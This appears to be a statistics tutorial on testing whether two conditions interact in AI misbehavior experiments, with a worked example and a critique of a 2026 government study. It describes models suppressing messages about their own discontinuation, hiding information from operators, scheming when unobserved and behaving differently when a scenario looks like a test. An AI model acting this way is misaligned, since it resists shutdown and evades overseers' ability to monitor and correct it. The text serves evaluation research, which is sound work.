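# Showing that two conditions do not interact: equivalence tests and Bayesian evidence for misbehavior rates in AI experiments

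## Why does a non-significant interaction not show that there is none?

Researchers who study the safety of language models often put a model in a made-up situation, called a scenario, that gives it an opportunity to misbehave. It might hide a message from its operators or leak a confidential file. Each scenario has its own text and setting. A run is one transcript of a model in a scenario, and the misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which the model does what the study defines as misbehavior.

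Researchers who study AI misbehavior often test which features of a scenario raise its rate. One candidate is a goal conflict, in which the model is instructed to pursue one aim while the people around it pursue another. Another is a threat of replacement, in which the model reads that its operators plan to retire it. A further question is whether the two together produce more misbehavior than their separate effects predict. If so, an evaluator who has tested each condition alone will underestimate the danger when both occur at once; otherwise, the evaluator can roughly predict the combined rate from the separate results. Statisticians say that two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. A test that finds no "significant" interaction does not prove that none exists, though researchers often take it as proof.

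### Four cells and one contrast

A 2×2 factorial experiment runs all four combinations (cells) of two conditions, each absent or present. Medical researchers have long used this design to test two treatments at once, giving some patients treatment A, some B, some both and some neither. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) defines an interaction as a case where the effect of one treatment depends on whether participants also receive the other. The same definition applies to AI experiments, with "condition" in place of "treatment".

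Take an invented experiment with 500 runs in each cell. It will serve as the example from here on.

| Cell | Runs | Runs with misbehavior | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Goal conflict only | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Replacement threat only | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Both conditions | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The conflict alone adds 4 percentage points to the starting rate of 2%, and the threat alone adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 9%, but it is 10%. This 1-point difference is the interaction contrast, D, which equals the rate with both conditions, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither.

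D = 10 − 6 − 5 + 2 = +1 percentage point

(Whether an interaction is present can depend on measuring effects as differences or as ratios, as Kahan and colleagues warn. Here D is a difference.)

One point is an estimate, and a second experiment of the same kind would probably give another figure, because a model does not respond identically every time. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a single rate p from n independent runs it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which comes to 1.34 points for the cell with both conditions. D draws on four cells, so it picks up chance variation from all of them:

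SE(D) = √[(0.02×0.98 + 0.06×0.94 + 0.05×0.95 + 0.10×0.90) / 500] = 0.0207, or 2.07 points

The standard error is thus about twice the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −3.1 to +5.1 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true D, but this particular one may not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that readers who see intervals make fewer flat claims that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

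The p-value is calculated by assuming that the true D is exactly zero. Under that assumption, an experiment of this size would give an estimate at least 1 point away from zero, in either direction, about 63% of the time, so p is about 0.63. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is far from significant.

### What a high p-value leaves open

The p-value calculation assumes that there is no interaction. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, the p-value therefore cannot measure how likely that assumption is to be true. A high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no interaction.

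The data may be just as unsurprising if there is an interaction. Suppose the true D in the invented experiment is +2 points. The estimate of +1 is then one point too low instead of one point too high, and the p-value against +2 is again 0.63, so this calculation does not favor zero over +2. A true D of +4 gives a p-value of about 0.15, also far from rejection. Even +5, with a p-value of about 0.05, is just inside the upper end of the 95% interval and is narrowly not rejected. An extra 5 points would mean a misbehavior rate of 14% where the separate effects predict 9%. A paper that reported "no interaction (p = 0.63)" would not tell its readers that the data are compatible with an interaction this large.

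*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can occur either because there is no difference worth caring about, or because there is one and the study had too few observations, or too variable ones, to detect it reliably. The p-value does not distinguish between these two causes. If the invented experiment had only 100 runs per cell and the same four rates, D would still be +1, but its standard error would rise to 4.6 points, its interval would run from −8.1 to +10.1, and the p-value would rise to 0.83. A reader who took high p-values as support for "no interaction" would find this smaller experiment more convincing, even though its data are compatible with a much wider range of interactions.

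Repeating the study and getting another non-significant result does not by itself show that there is no interaction. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticize large replication projects that counted a non-significant result in both the original study and the repeat as a successful replication. They point out that two studies can almost always meet this criterion if their samples are small enough.

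*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* describes one acceptable way to go from a non-significant result to acting as if there were no effect. Researchers state in advance which effect they are looking for and run a study large enough to have a high chance of detecting it. If the result is non-significant, they may act as though the effect were absent, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. The invented experiment does not meet this standard for an extra 5 points, because with 500 runs per cell it would detect an excess of that size only about 62% of the time. In the style the article recommends, it would be more accurate to report that the interaction was not significant but that the interval still includes values of practical importance.

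This error is common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Strict coding accounts for some of this. The coders counted wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error, and when an article had both correct and incorrect statements, they often chose the incorrect one as more revealing. But 54% to 62% explicitly claimed that there was no effect in people in general, which is harder to excuse as loose phrasing. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. No article stated the smallest effect that would have mattered to the researchers.

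This mistake is especially likely with interactions, because they are harder to estimate than the effects of single conditions. In the invented experiment, the effect of a goal conflict, averaged over runs with and without the threat, is 4.5 points with a standard error of 1.03. The standard error of D, from the same 2,000 runs, is exactly twice as large. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, note that factorial medical trials that test two treatments with the sample size needed for one can usually detect only very large interactions. They therefore ask for the estimated interaction and its interval, and warn against reading a large p-value as evidence that no interaction exists.

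Their own example of good reporting shows that readers need more than an interval to judge whether an interaction matters. In a dental trial, the interaction for bleeding gums was 1.7, with an interval from −3.8 to 7.3, and the trial report describes it as "neither statistically nor clinically significant". The interval supports the first claim because it includes zero. Judging the second requires a figure for how much extra bleeding would matter to patients, and the quoted passage gives none.

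### A large AI study and its appendix

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published one of the largest experiments on what makes language models misbehave. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 scenarios, which it calls environments, where a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended its own discontinuation. The experiment varied 12 factors at random and independently of each other, including goal conflict and threats to the model, across 628,653 runs of 23 models. Goal conflicts and explicit goal instructions had the largest effects among the factors that bear on a model's incentives, according to the plain-language summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* Each multiplied the rate of misbehavior by roughly 1.5,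 depending on how capable the models were.

The main analysis by Järviniemi and colleagues doesn't test for interactions. It uses logistic regression, a standard method that works with odds (the number of runs with misbehavior for each run without it), without interaction terms. It therefore assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the settings of the other eleven. Assuming no interaction is common and often sensible, but nobody can cite that assumption as a result.

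Appendix J.5 makes the same point, describing it as plausible that the factors interact in ways that matter. It also reports one exploratory check on action efficacy, which is whether the misbehavior would achieve its intended effect. A model that schemes toward a goal should care most about efficacy when it has a goal and nobody is watching, so the check tested whether efficacy had a larger effect when the model had a goal instruction, when there was no oversight, or under particular instructions about how to reason. The check "did not find any significant results", and the paper gives three reasons for not going further: estimates of interactions are more uncertain, many interactions would probably average out across models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than the effects of single factors.

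These are reasonable grounds for spending research time elsewhere, but none of them is evidence that the interactions are absent, and the paper does not claim to have shown that they are. The appendix gives no estimates or intervals for the interactions, so a reader cannot tell whether the check ruled out large interactions or had little chance of detecting them.

The large number of runs does not show that there is no interaction either. The study sampled more heavily from conditions expected to provoke misbehavior, so only 15% of runs had an ineffective action and only 11% had no goal instruction. Both together should occur in fewer than 2% of runs, or about 10,000, spread over 23 models and 11 environments. That leaves about 40 runs for each pairing of a model with an environment, which would measure a rate of 10% with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Pooled across all the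 pairings, the 10,000 runs might well give a narrow interval for the interaction, which others could calculate from the released code and transcripts.

Action efficacy was also a difficult factor to use for the check. Its own effect was small, and Järviniemi and colleagues think they often signaled it more subtly than goal conflicts or threats, which could fill several paragraphs of a scenario. They do not know how closely the models' beliefs about efficacy matched what they intended. If a model did not recognize that its action would fail, the check could find no difference even though the model would have responded to a clearer signal.

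Results in another of the paper's appendices suggest that the settings could still interact. For a few pairings of model and environment, the researchers reran a sample of configurations until each had 30 runs, to see how far the settings determine the model's behavior. They compared this with what their regression could predict. Even with further factors specific to each environment, the regression captured only about half of the predictable variation on average. Interactions may account for part of the rest, but so may anything else the formula leaves out. The check in appendix J.5 also did not include the pair in the invented example, goal conflict and threat of replacement, although the study varied both.

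An experiment on two conditions can end in one of three verdicts about their interaction, similar to those Tomek and colleagues give for effects in general. The researchers have shown an interaction if their data rule out zero. They have shown that any interaction is negligible if their data rule out every value large enough to matter, but they must have said, preferably beforehand, how large that is. In a very large experiment both may hold, and the interaction is then real but too small to act on. If neither holds, the question is undecided. The invented experiment is undecided for anyone who would act on an extra 3 points of misbehavior, since its interval contains both 0 and 3. The check in appendix J.5 is also undecided, based on its published results.

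## What does "no extra misbehavior" mean?

Whether two conditions interact depends on the rate researchers would expect without an interaction. The interaction contrast D takes that rate to be the sum of the separate effects, which is 9% in the invented experiment. Drug researchers and epidemiologists also use other rules for predicting a combined effect. Using the same three rates, five common rules predict combined rates from 6% to 15%.

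In the formulas below, N is the misbehavior rate with neither condition (2%), G the rate with only the goal conflict (6%), T the rate with only the replacement threat (5%), and B the rate with both. The odds of a rate p are p/(1 − p).

| Meaning of "no extra misbehavior" | Formula | Predicted B | Observed 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the worse condition alone | B = the larger of G and T | 6% | 4 points higher |
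| Independent action | 1 − B = (1 − G)(1 − T)/(1 − N) | 8.9% | 1.1 points higher |
| Additivity | B = G + T − N | 9% | 1 point higher |
| Odds ratios multiply | odds(B) = odds(G) × odds(T)/odds(N) | 14.1% | 4.1 points lower |
| Risk ratios multiply | B = G × T/N | 15% | 5 points lower |

### Predictions from separate causes

In every 100 runs, the conflict alone adds 4 cases of misbehavior and the threat alone adds 3. How many they add together depends on how much the affected runs overlap. If the threat causes misbehavior only in runs where the conflict would too, it adds nothing to the conflict's effect and the combined rate is 2 + 4 = 6%. If they affect entirely different runs, the combined rate is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9%. If the runs overlap only by chance, the rate is slightly below 9%.

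Drug researchers call the 6% rule the "highest single agent". It compares a combination's effect with the larger of the two drugs' separate effects. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) point out in *Analysis of drug combinations* that exceeding this level is very limited evidence of synergy, which means an effect greater than the separate effects predict. Two drugs whose effects add up would exceed it too. Evaluators of AI systems rely on the same rule if they test one condition at a time and treat the highest rate they find as the worst case. They would be wrong in the invented experiment, because the rate with both conditions is 4 percentage points above the rate with the conflict alone, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 7.4.

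Independent action, also called Bliss independence, is the rule for overlap by chance. C. I. Bliss described it in a 1939 article on poisons. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* recounts his example of an organism exposed to two deadly compounds that do not affect each other and perhaps damage different vital systems. The organism lives only if it survives both. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* (Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin, 2020) derives a version that allows for a background rate. The invented experiment needs this version because some runs show misbehavior with neither condition.

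A run then has three possible sources of misbehavior: the ordinary scenario, the conflict and the threat. It is free of misbehavior only if it escapes all the sources present. If the sources are independent, the probabilities of escaping them multiply. Call these probabilities n, g and t:

- Neither condition: 1 − N = n
- Goal conflict only: 1 − G = n × g
- Replacement threat only: 1 − T = n × t
- Both conditions: 1 − B = n × g × t

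Solving the first three lines for n, g and t and putting the results into the fourth gives

1 − B = (1 − G)(1 − T)/(1 − N) = 0.94 × 0.95/0.98 = 0.911

so B is 8.9%. The formula that drug researchers usually print, B = G + T − G × T, has no background rate. Anyone who put the raw rates into it would get 10.7%, because it counts the 2% twice, and would wrongly conclude that the observed 10% was less than independent action predicts.

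Bliss also allowed for overlap that is not due to chance. His general formula, as *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical models, presents it, includes a correlation r between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. If the stronger drug alone affects a share E₁ and the weaker a share E₂, then

combined share = E₁ + E₂ × (1 − E₁) × (1 − r)

With r = 0, this is independent action. With r = 1, the second term disappears and the combination has the same effect as the stronger drug alone. If the runs susceptible to a goal conflict also tend to be susceptible to a threat, the combined rate should therefore be between 6% and 8.9%.

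Additivity means that the increases over the baseline add up, so B − N = (G − N) + (T − N), or B = G + T − N. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, describe additivity as an approximation to independent action when rates are low. The gap between the two predictions is (G − N)(T − N)/(1 − N), or 0.12 percentage points in the example. The gap is wider at higher rates. If all three rates were ten times as high (20%, 60% and 50%), additivity would predict 90% and independent action 75%.

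In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol show that if neither condition ever prevents misbehavior, a positive D (here, a true combined rate above 9%) means that some runs misbehave only when both conditions are present. Runs that would misbehave under at least one condition alone can account for at most 9%, because overlap between the two groups can only lower the total. The assumption may not hold for language models, since a threat might make a model more cautious in some runs. Without it, B must exceed G + T, here 11%, to support the same conclusion, so the observed 10% would not be enough even if it were exact.

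A D of zero does not prove that the two conditions act separately, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose 1 run in 100 would show misbehavior under either condition alone, and another 1 in 100 would show it only under both together. The overlap lowers the combined rate by a point and the joint effect raises it by a point, leaving it at exactly 9%. Howard and Webster give this same reason for why additivity does not prove that two causes act separately. A D of zero describes the average over many runs, which is enough to predict a rate but not to explain it.

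### Predictions from ratios

A risk ratio is one rate divided by another. The conflict multiplies the baseline rate by 6/2 = 3 and the threat multiplies it by 5/2 = 2.5. If both ratios still apply when the conditions occur together, the combined rate is 2% × 3 × 2.5 = 15%. In symbols, B = N × (G/N) × (T/N) = G × T/N.

This rule suits causes that act at successive stages. Suppose a model can suppress a message only if it first notices the opportunity, which it does in 20% of runs, and then decides to take it, which it does in 10% of those. The misbehavior rate is 2%. A threat that raises the rate of noticing to 50% brings the misbehavior rate to 5%, and a conflict that raises the rate of deciding to 30% brings it to 6%. With both, the misbehavior rate is 50% × 30% = 15%, although each condition has the same effect on its own stage as it had alone. VanderWeele and Knol give a similar example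 with two stages of a disease. For the same reason, *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, favors multiplication where early risk factors make a group vulnerable to later ones.

Järviniemi and colleagues use logistic regression without interaction terms, which assumes that odds ratios multiply. The baseline odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. The conflict multiplies the odds by 3.13 and the threat multiplies them by 2.58, so the odds with both are 0.0204 × 3.13 × 2.58 = 0.165, which is a rate of 0.165/1.165 = 14.1%. This is close to the 15% from risk ratios because misbehavior is fairly rare, and the odds of a rare event are almost equal to its rate.

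At high rates, odds ratios and risk ratios give very different predictions. With rates of 20%, 60% and 50%, odds ratios predict a combined rate of 86%, while risk ratios predict 150%, which is impossible. Additivity can also predict more than 100%, but odds ratios never do, which is one practical reason to use logistic regression.

### Why the scale matters

On the additive scale, researchers measure effects as differences between rates; on the ratio scale, they measure them as ratios. The absence of interaction on one scale usually implies its presence on the other. To prove this for risk ratios, subtract the additive prediction from the ratio prediction:

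G × T/N − (G + T − N) = (G × T − G × N − T × N + N²)/N = (G − N)(T − N)/N

The result is zero only if G = N or T = N, which means that one of the conditions has no effect. If both have an effect and the baseline is not zero, the predictions differ and B cannot match both. In the example the gap is 0.04 × 0.03/0.02 = 0.06, or 6 points. With a baseline of zero, the ratios do not exist. (The proof does not carry over to odds ratios, which can agree with additivity. With a baseline of 30% and a rate of 50% under each condition alone, both predict 70%.)

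VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction without specifying the scale is uninformative, because it amounts to saying that both causes have some effect. Even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale. In a lung cancer study they use as an example, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. If the two increases in risk simply added, the risk with both would be about 1.5%, and if the risk ratios multiplied, it would be about 5.8%. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale but negative on the ratio scale.

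A study can also miss the interaction on both scales, even though an interaction must exist on at least one of them if both conditions have real effects. In the invented experiment, each condition alone raised the rate by more than 2.5 standard errors. But D has a p-value of 0.63, and on the ratio scale the observed rate is 0.67 times the predicted one, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.55 and a p-value of about 0.35, so neither interaction is significant.

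### Which scale to prefer

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for odds ratios. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the first is a much larger relative change. Moving from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds, and they think these changes should be treated as equal. They wanted to infer models' underlying tendencies from how behavior changes with the situation, and they pooled models and environments with different baseline rates. Odds ratios suit this purpose because the baseline does not dominate them.

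Some evidence from medicine supports this. VanderWeele and Knol cite a comparison of 125 meta-analyses, each of which combined several studies of one question. Effects varied detectably between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. If ratios are more stable, a ratio estimated in one setting is more useful in another. But they caution that the tests may simply have had less power to detect variation in odds ratios.

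The argument for using differences is that they count additional cases. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both mean 400 more runs with misbehavior per 10,000, so an operator has the same extra work dealing with the consequences. Differences also show where a remedy would prevent the most harm. In the invented experiment, removing the goal conflict would prevent 400 cases per 10,000 runs without the threat and 500 with it. But the conflict triples the rate without the threat and only doubles it with the threat, so an operator who could remove the conflict from only some deployments, and chose them by risk ratio, would choose the ones where removing it prevents fewer cases.

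VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with a scarce drug. Giving 100 doses to one group would cure three extra patients, and giving them to another would cure five, although the risk ratio is higher in the first group. Their real example is factor V Leiden, a genetic mutation that increases the risk of blood clots about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in women with and without the mutation, so there is almost no interaction on the ratio scale. A doctor who concluded that the mutation was irrelevant to prescribing would overlook a much larger absolute increase in risk among the women who carry it.

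Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues reject the risk-ratio rule on principle. They define two causes as interacting if the pathways from them to the effect meet at any point, and show that without interaction the probabilities of escaping the effect multiply, as in independent action. This result depends on their definition, which is open to dispute. It would count noticing and deciding as interacting because both belong to one process, even if neither condition changed the other's contribution. Researchers also cannot infer the process from the rates. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism. A combined rate of 15% would be consistent with two stages but would not prove that they exist.

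Toxicologists also object to all five rules because two conditions may be two doses of the same thing. A goal conflict and a replacement threat might both work by suggesting that the model's operators are against it. The combined rate would then depend on how the model responds to a double dose. Howard and Webster describe an experiment on yeast with eight estrogen-like chemicals, each at a dose that had almost no effect alone. The mixture's effect was about 20 times the sum of the separate effects. Toxicologists did not regard this as an interaction, because the chemicals act in the same way and their doses, suitably weighted, predicted the result. Checking whether two conditions act like this requires testing each at several strengths. Foucquier and Guedj relay advice that experiments with fewer than three dose levels are unlikely to demonstrate synergy, and a 2×2 experiment tests each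 condition at only one level besides zero.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, in which 61% of the studies assessed an interaction or something similar but only one study gave a measure on the additive scale. This is probably because standard software for logistic regression produces the ratio automatically. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, offer template tables for reporting both. In an AI experiment with two conditions, publishing the counts for all four cells would let readers calculate any of the five predictions.

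The additive scale is better for deciding whether separate tests can safely be used to predict the combined rate. It predicts a rate that an evaluator can compare directly with a limit, and independent action predicts nearly the same rate when misbehavior is as rare as in the example. Odds ratios are more useful for comparing how strongly different models respond to a condition.

### No more, or neither more nor less?

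"No interaction" rules out both a positive D, which VanderWeele and Knol call super-additive, and a negative D, which they call sub-additive, unless D is too small to matter. Researchers need this two-sided claim if they want to say that a model responds to conflicts and threats separately. If the additive prediction is 9%, a true combined rate of 5% would contradict this claim just as much as a rate of 13%.

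A safety argument usually needs only the one-sided claim that the combined rate is at most negligibly higher than predicted. An evaluator who has accepted a rate of 9% has no reason to object if the true rate is 5%. A rate far below the prediction may still deserve investigation. The model might behave better when both conditions are present because such an extreme scenario looks like a test, and the low rate would then poorly predict its behavior in use.

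The choice of scale matters even more for a one-sided claim. When both conditions raise the rate, the risk-ratio prediction exceeds the additive one by (G − N)(T − N)/N, which is always positive. Suppose the true combined rate in the example were 14%. A researcher using either kind of ratio could correctly report no more misbehavior than predicted, even though D would be +5 points. An evaluator who had planned for 9% would face over 50% more cases than expected. To support that plan, the researcher would have to show that B does not exceed G + T − N by an amount that matters.

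## How do two one-sided tests work on an interaction?

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest interaction that would change a conclusion or a decision. It sets the equivalence margin, the bounds around zero within which an interaction counts as negligible. If the evaluator in the invented experiment decided in advance that an interaction of less than 5 percentage points in either direction would not affect her plans, her margin is ±5 points. Two one-sided tests (TOST) check whether the data rule out every interaction at or beyond the margin.

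The procedure comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much active ingredient into the blood as the original. In the 1980s many analysts still tried to show this by testing for a difference and getting a non-significant result. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, argued that two one-sided tests were the better method. Daniël Lakens popularized them in psychology with a practical guide in 2017.

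### The two tests

An ordinary test starts by assuming that D is zero. TOST starts by assuming that the interaction is large enough to matter, and tries to reject that. With a margin of M points, the assumption has two parts, which are the two null hypotheses:

- D is −M or lower
- D is +M or higher

Each has its own test statistic, which is the distance in standard errors from the estimate to that end of the margin. With D̂ for the estimate,

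z(lower) = (D̂ + M)/SE

z(upper) = (M − D̂)/SE

Researchers declare equivalence only if both statistics exceed 1.645, a value that chance variation alone would exceed 5% of the time if D were exactly at that end of the margin. (Schuirmann used slightly higher cut-offs because his studies were small. With 2,000 runs the difference disappears.)

In the invented experiment D̂ is +1 and its standard error is 2.07. With a margin of ±5, z(lower) is 6/2.07 = 2.90 and z(upper) is 4/2.07 = 1.94, so both null hypotheses fall. Smaller margins do not pass:

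| Margin | p-value against the lower end | p-value against the upper end | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 0.002 | 0.026 | Yes |
| ±4 points | 0.008 | 0.07 | No |
| ±3 points | 0.026 | 0.17 | No |

Both tests have to succeed, so researchers report the larger p-value as the overall result, here 0.026 for ±5 and 0.17 for ±3. If either test fails, that does not show that there is an interaction. Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same two drugs could still establish their equivalence, and further runs could likewise establish equivalence here.

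### Why a 90% interval gives a 5% error rate

The upper test succeeds when (M − D̂)/SE is above 1.645, or equivalently when D̂ + 1.645 × SE is below M. The lower test succeeds when D̂ − 1.645 × SE is above −M. D̂ − 1.645 × SE and D̂ + 1.645 × SE are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. TOST therefore succeeds exactly when the whole interval is between −M and +M. The interval here is 1 ± 3.4, or −2.4 to +4.4 points, which fits inside ±5 but not inside ±4 or ±3.

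When the true D is outside the margin, a 90% interval leads us to wrongly conclude equivalence at most 5% of the time, not 10%, because D cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once. Suppose D is exactly +5. The upper test then passes 5% of the time, and because the lower test must pass too, the error rate can't be higher than that. If D is above +5, the upper test passes even less often.

Researchers also do not have to correct for running two tests. TOST is an intersection-union test, in which every part must succeed, so each part can use the full 5%. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger contrasts this with a union-intersection test, in which each part needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

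A 5% TOST matches a 90% confidence interval only when the interval has equal tails. Berger and Hsu, in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, warn that the match does not hold in general. For example, a 90% interval could fall entirely below the true value 8% of the time and entirely above it 2% of the time. A researcher who used that interval for TOST could wrongly declare equivalence up to 8% of the time.

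The interval also shows when an experiment is too small for its margin. If the last cell had contained 45 cases of misbehavior instead of 50, the rates would have been additive, with D̂ = 0. The 90% interval would still have run from −3.3 to +3.3, so the experiment had practically no chance of showing equivalence within ±3.

### What TOST replaced

Schuirmann criticized the "power approach", in which analysts first tested for a difference at the 5% level. If they found no significant difference, they estimated the study's power, which here means its chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. If the power was at least 80%, they declared equivalence.

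One of his examples shows the problem with this. The margin is ±20 units, the study has about 12 subjects, and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the result counts as equivalence under the power approach. With a standard error of 2, the difference is significant, so the result no longer counts as equivalence, even though the estimate is the same and more precise. TOST reverses both verdicts, because the 90% interval extends to about 20.9, just outside the margin, with a standard error of 6 and is well inside the margin with a standard error of 2.

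Many users believed the power approach had a 5% error rate because they tested for a difference at that level. Schuirmann calculated that the rate could reach 6.0% in a study of this size and 9.6% in a larger one, and that the maximum approached 20% as studies grew. In very precise studies the error rate dropped to almost zero, but only because the method rejected equivalence for nearly every difference, including those far too small to matter.

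### Testing for harmful excess only

A safety argument that needs only an upper limit on the combined rate doesn't require the lower test. Lancaster University's teaching notes *Equivalence Trials* use "equivalence" for the two-sided claim and "non-inferiority" for the one-sided claim. For misbehavior rates, "one-sided margin test" is a clearer name than "non-inferiority". Its only null hypothesis is that D is +M or higher, and the test succeeds if the upper end of the 90% interval is below M.

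This does not change the result in the invented experiment, because the estimate is above zero and the upper test was already the harder of the two to pass. The p-values remain 0.026 for a margin of 5 and 0.17 for a margin of 3. The two procedures can give different results when the combined rate is lower than predicted. Suppose only 30 of the 500 runs with both conditions, or 6%, had shown misbehavior. D̂ would be −3, with a standard error of 1.90 and a 90% interval of −6.1 to +0.1. TOST would fail at ±5, because the data would not exclude a negative interaction of more than 5 points. The one-sided test would succeed even with a margin of 3 (p = 0.0008). The evaluator could plan for a rate of at most 3 points above the prediction, but she could not report that the two conditions act separately.

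### Significant and negligible at once

In a very large experiment, an interaction can be both significant and negligible. Suppose the invented experiment had 10,000 runs per cell and the same four rates. D̂ would still be +1, but its standard error would shrink to 0.46. The ordinary test would give p = 0.03 and a 95% interval from +0.1 to +1.9, so the evaluator could conclude that the conditions interact. The 90% interval, +0.2 to +1.8, would be well inside ±3, so she could also conclude that the interaction is too small to matter. Cheng and Shao (2007), in *Exact Tests for Negligible Interaction in Two-Way Analysis of Variance/Covariance*, object to the ordinary test because a significant result does not show whether the interaction is large enough to affect researchers' main conclusion.

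*Gene-to-Population Level Responses to Multiple Stressors on the Rocky Shore*, an ecological study of combined stresses, labels a significant interaction "mild" if its 95% interval overlaps a band of ±5% around no interaction. An equivalence test is much stricter, because it requires the whole interval to lie inside the band. For an interaction measured as a ratio, the band runs from 0.95 to 1.05, so an interval from 1.04 to 3 would be labeled "mild" even though the data were compatible with a threefold departure from the prediction. The study presents the band only as a qualitative flag, but a reader could easily take "mild" to mean that the interaction has been shown to be small.

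### Intervals for a contrast of four rates

The test's conclusion is only as reliable as the interval behind it. The interval used so far is the Wald interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Escudeiro, Freitas and Afreixo, in *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions*, apply intervals of this kind to the same contrast in an experiment on diet and tumors in rats. Each of the four cells had 30 rats, of which 20, 14, 27 and 19 had tumors. The estimated interaction between fiber and fat is −6.7 points, and the 90% Wald interval runs from about −33 to +20.

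The Wald interval fails badly when observed rates are close to 0% or 100%. Each cell adds p(1 − p)/n to the square of the standard error, where p is its observed rate, so a cell at 0% or 100% adds nothing. If all four cells are at 0% or 100%, the interval has no width. For example, if each cell has 20 runs and none shows misbehavior, the Wald interval goes from 0 to 0, and TOST succeeds with any margin, however small. Yet a model with a true misbehavior rate of 10% would show no misbehavior in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

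Price and Bonett (2004), in *An Improved Confidence Interval for a Linear Function of Binomial Proportions*, proposed adding a small number of imaginary successes and failures to each cell before calculating anything. For k cells, the number is 2/k of each, so with four cells it is half a run with misbehavior and half a run without. An observed 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21, and the standard error can no longer be zero.

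Another method calculates a separate interval for each rate and then combines them. Statisticians often credit the general recipe to Zou and Donner, and Zou, Huang and Zhang (2009), in *A note on confidence interval estimation for a linear function*, apply it to sums and differences of proportions. They start from the Wilson interval, which works well for a single rate and is usually lopsided, extending further toward 50% than toward the nearer extreme. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of each cell's interval, the upper limit for D is

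D̂ + √[(u_B − B)² + (G − l_G)² + (T − l_T)² + (u_N − N)²]

The formula uses the upper ends for B and N, which are added to get D, and the lower ends for G and T, which are subtracted. The lower limit for D uses the opposite ends and subtracts the square root.

The bootstrap gives an interval for D without a formula. A computer draws a new sample of runs from the observed ones, with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. It calculates D for this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these D values are the ends of a 90% interval. The bootstrap does not help when a cell has no misbehavior, because samples drawn from 20 runs without misbehavior never contain any.

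| Method | 90% interval for the invented counts (500 runs per cell) | 90% interval for no misbehavior in 20 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −2.4 to +4.4 | 0 to 0 |
| Price and Bonett's adjustment | −2.4 to +4.4 | −10.9 to +10.9 |
| Combined Wilson intervals | −2.5 to +4.4 | −16.9 to +16.9 |
| Bootstrap | about −2.4 to +4.4 | 0 to 0 |

The choice of interval hardly matters with 500 runs per cell and no extreme rates, but it determines the result when there are few runs. Price and Bonett (2014), in *A comparison of two varying coefficient meta-analysis methods*, tested their adjustment against the combined intervals in simulations of averaged differences between rates. Their smallest case averages two differences, and it applies directly to interactions because D is twice the average of B − G and N − T. With true rates between 2% and 5% and between 10 and 100 observations per cell, their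 95% intervals contained the true value 98.3% of the time on average, compared with 98.9% for the combined intervals. Both were therefore wider than necessary, the combined ones more so. This is the safer error for TOST because an interval that is too wide makes equivalence harder to show. The combined intervals' coverage was worst when one group had rates near 90% and the other near 10%, where it could fall to about 90%.

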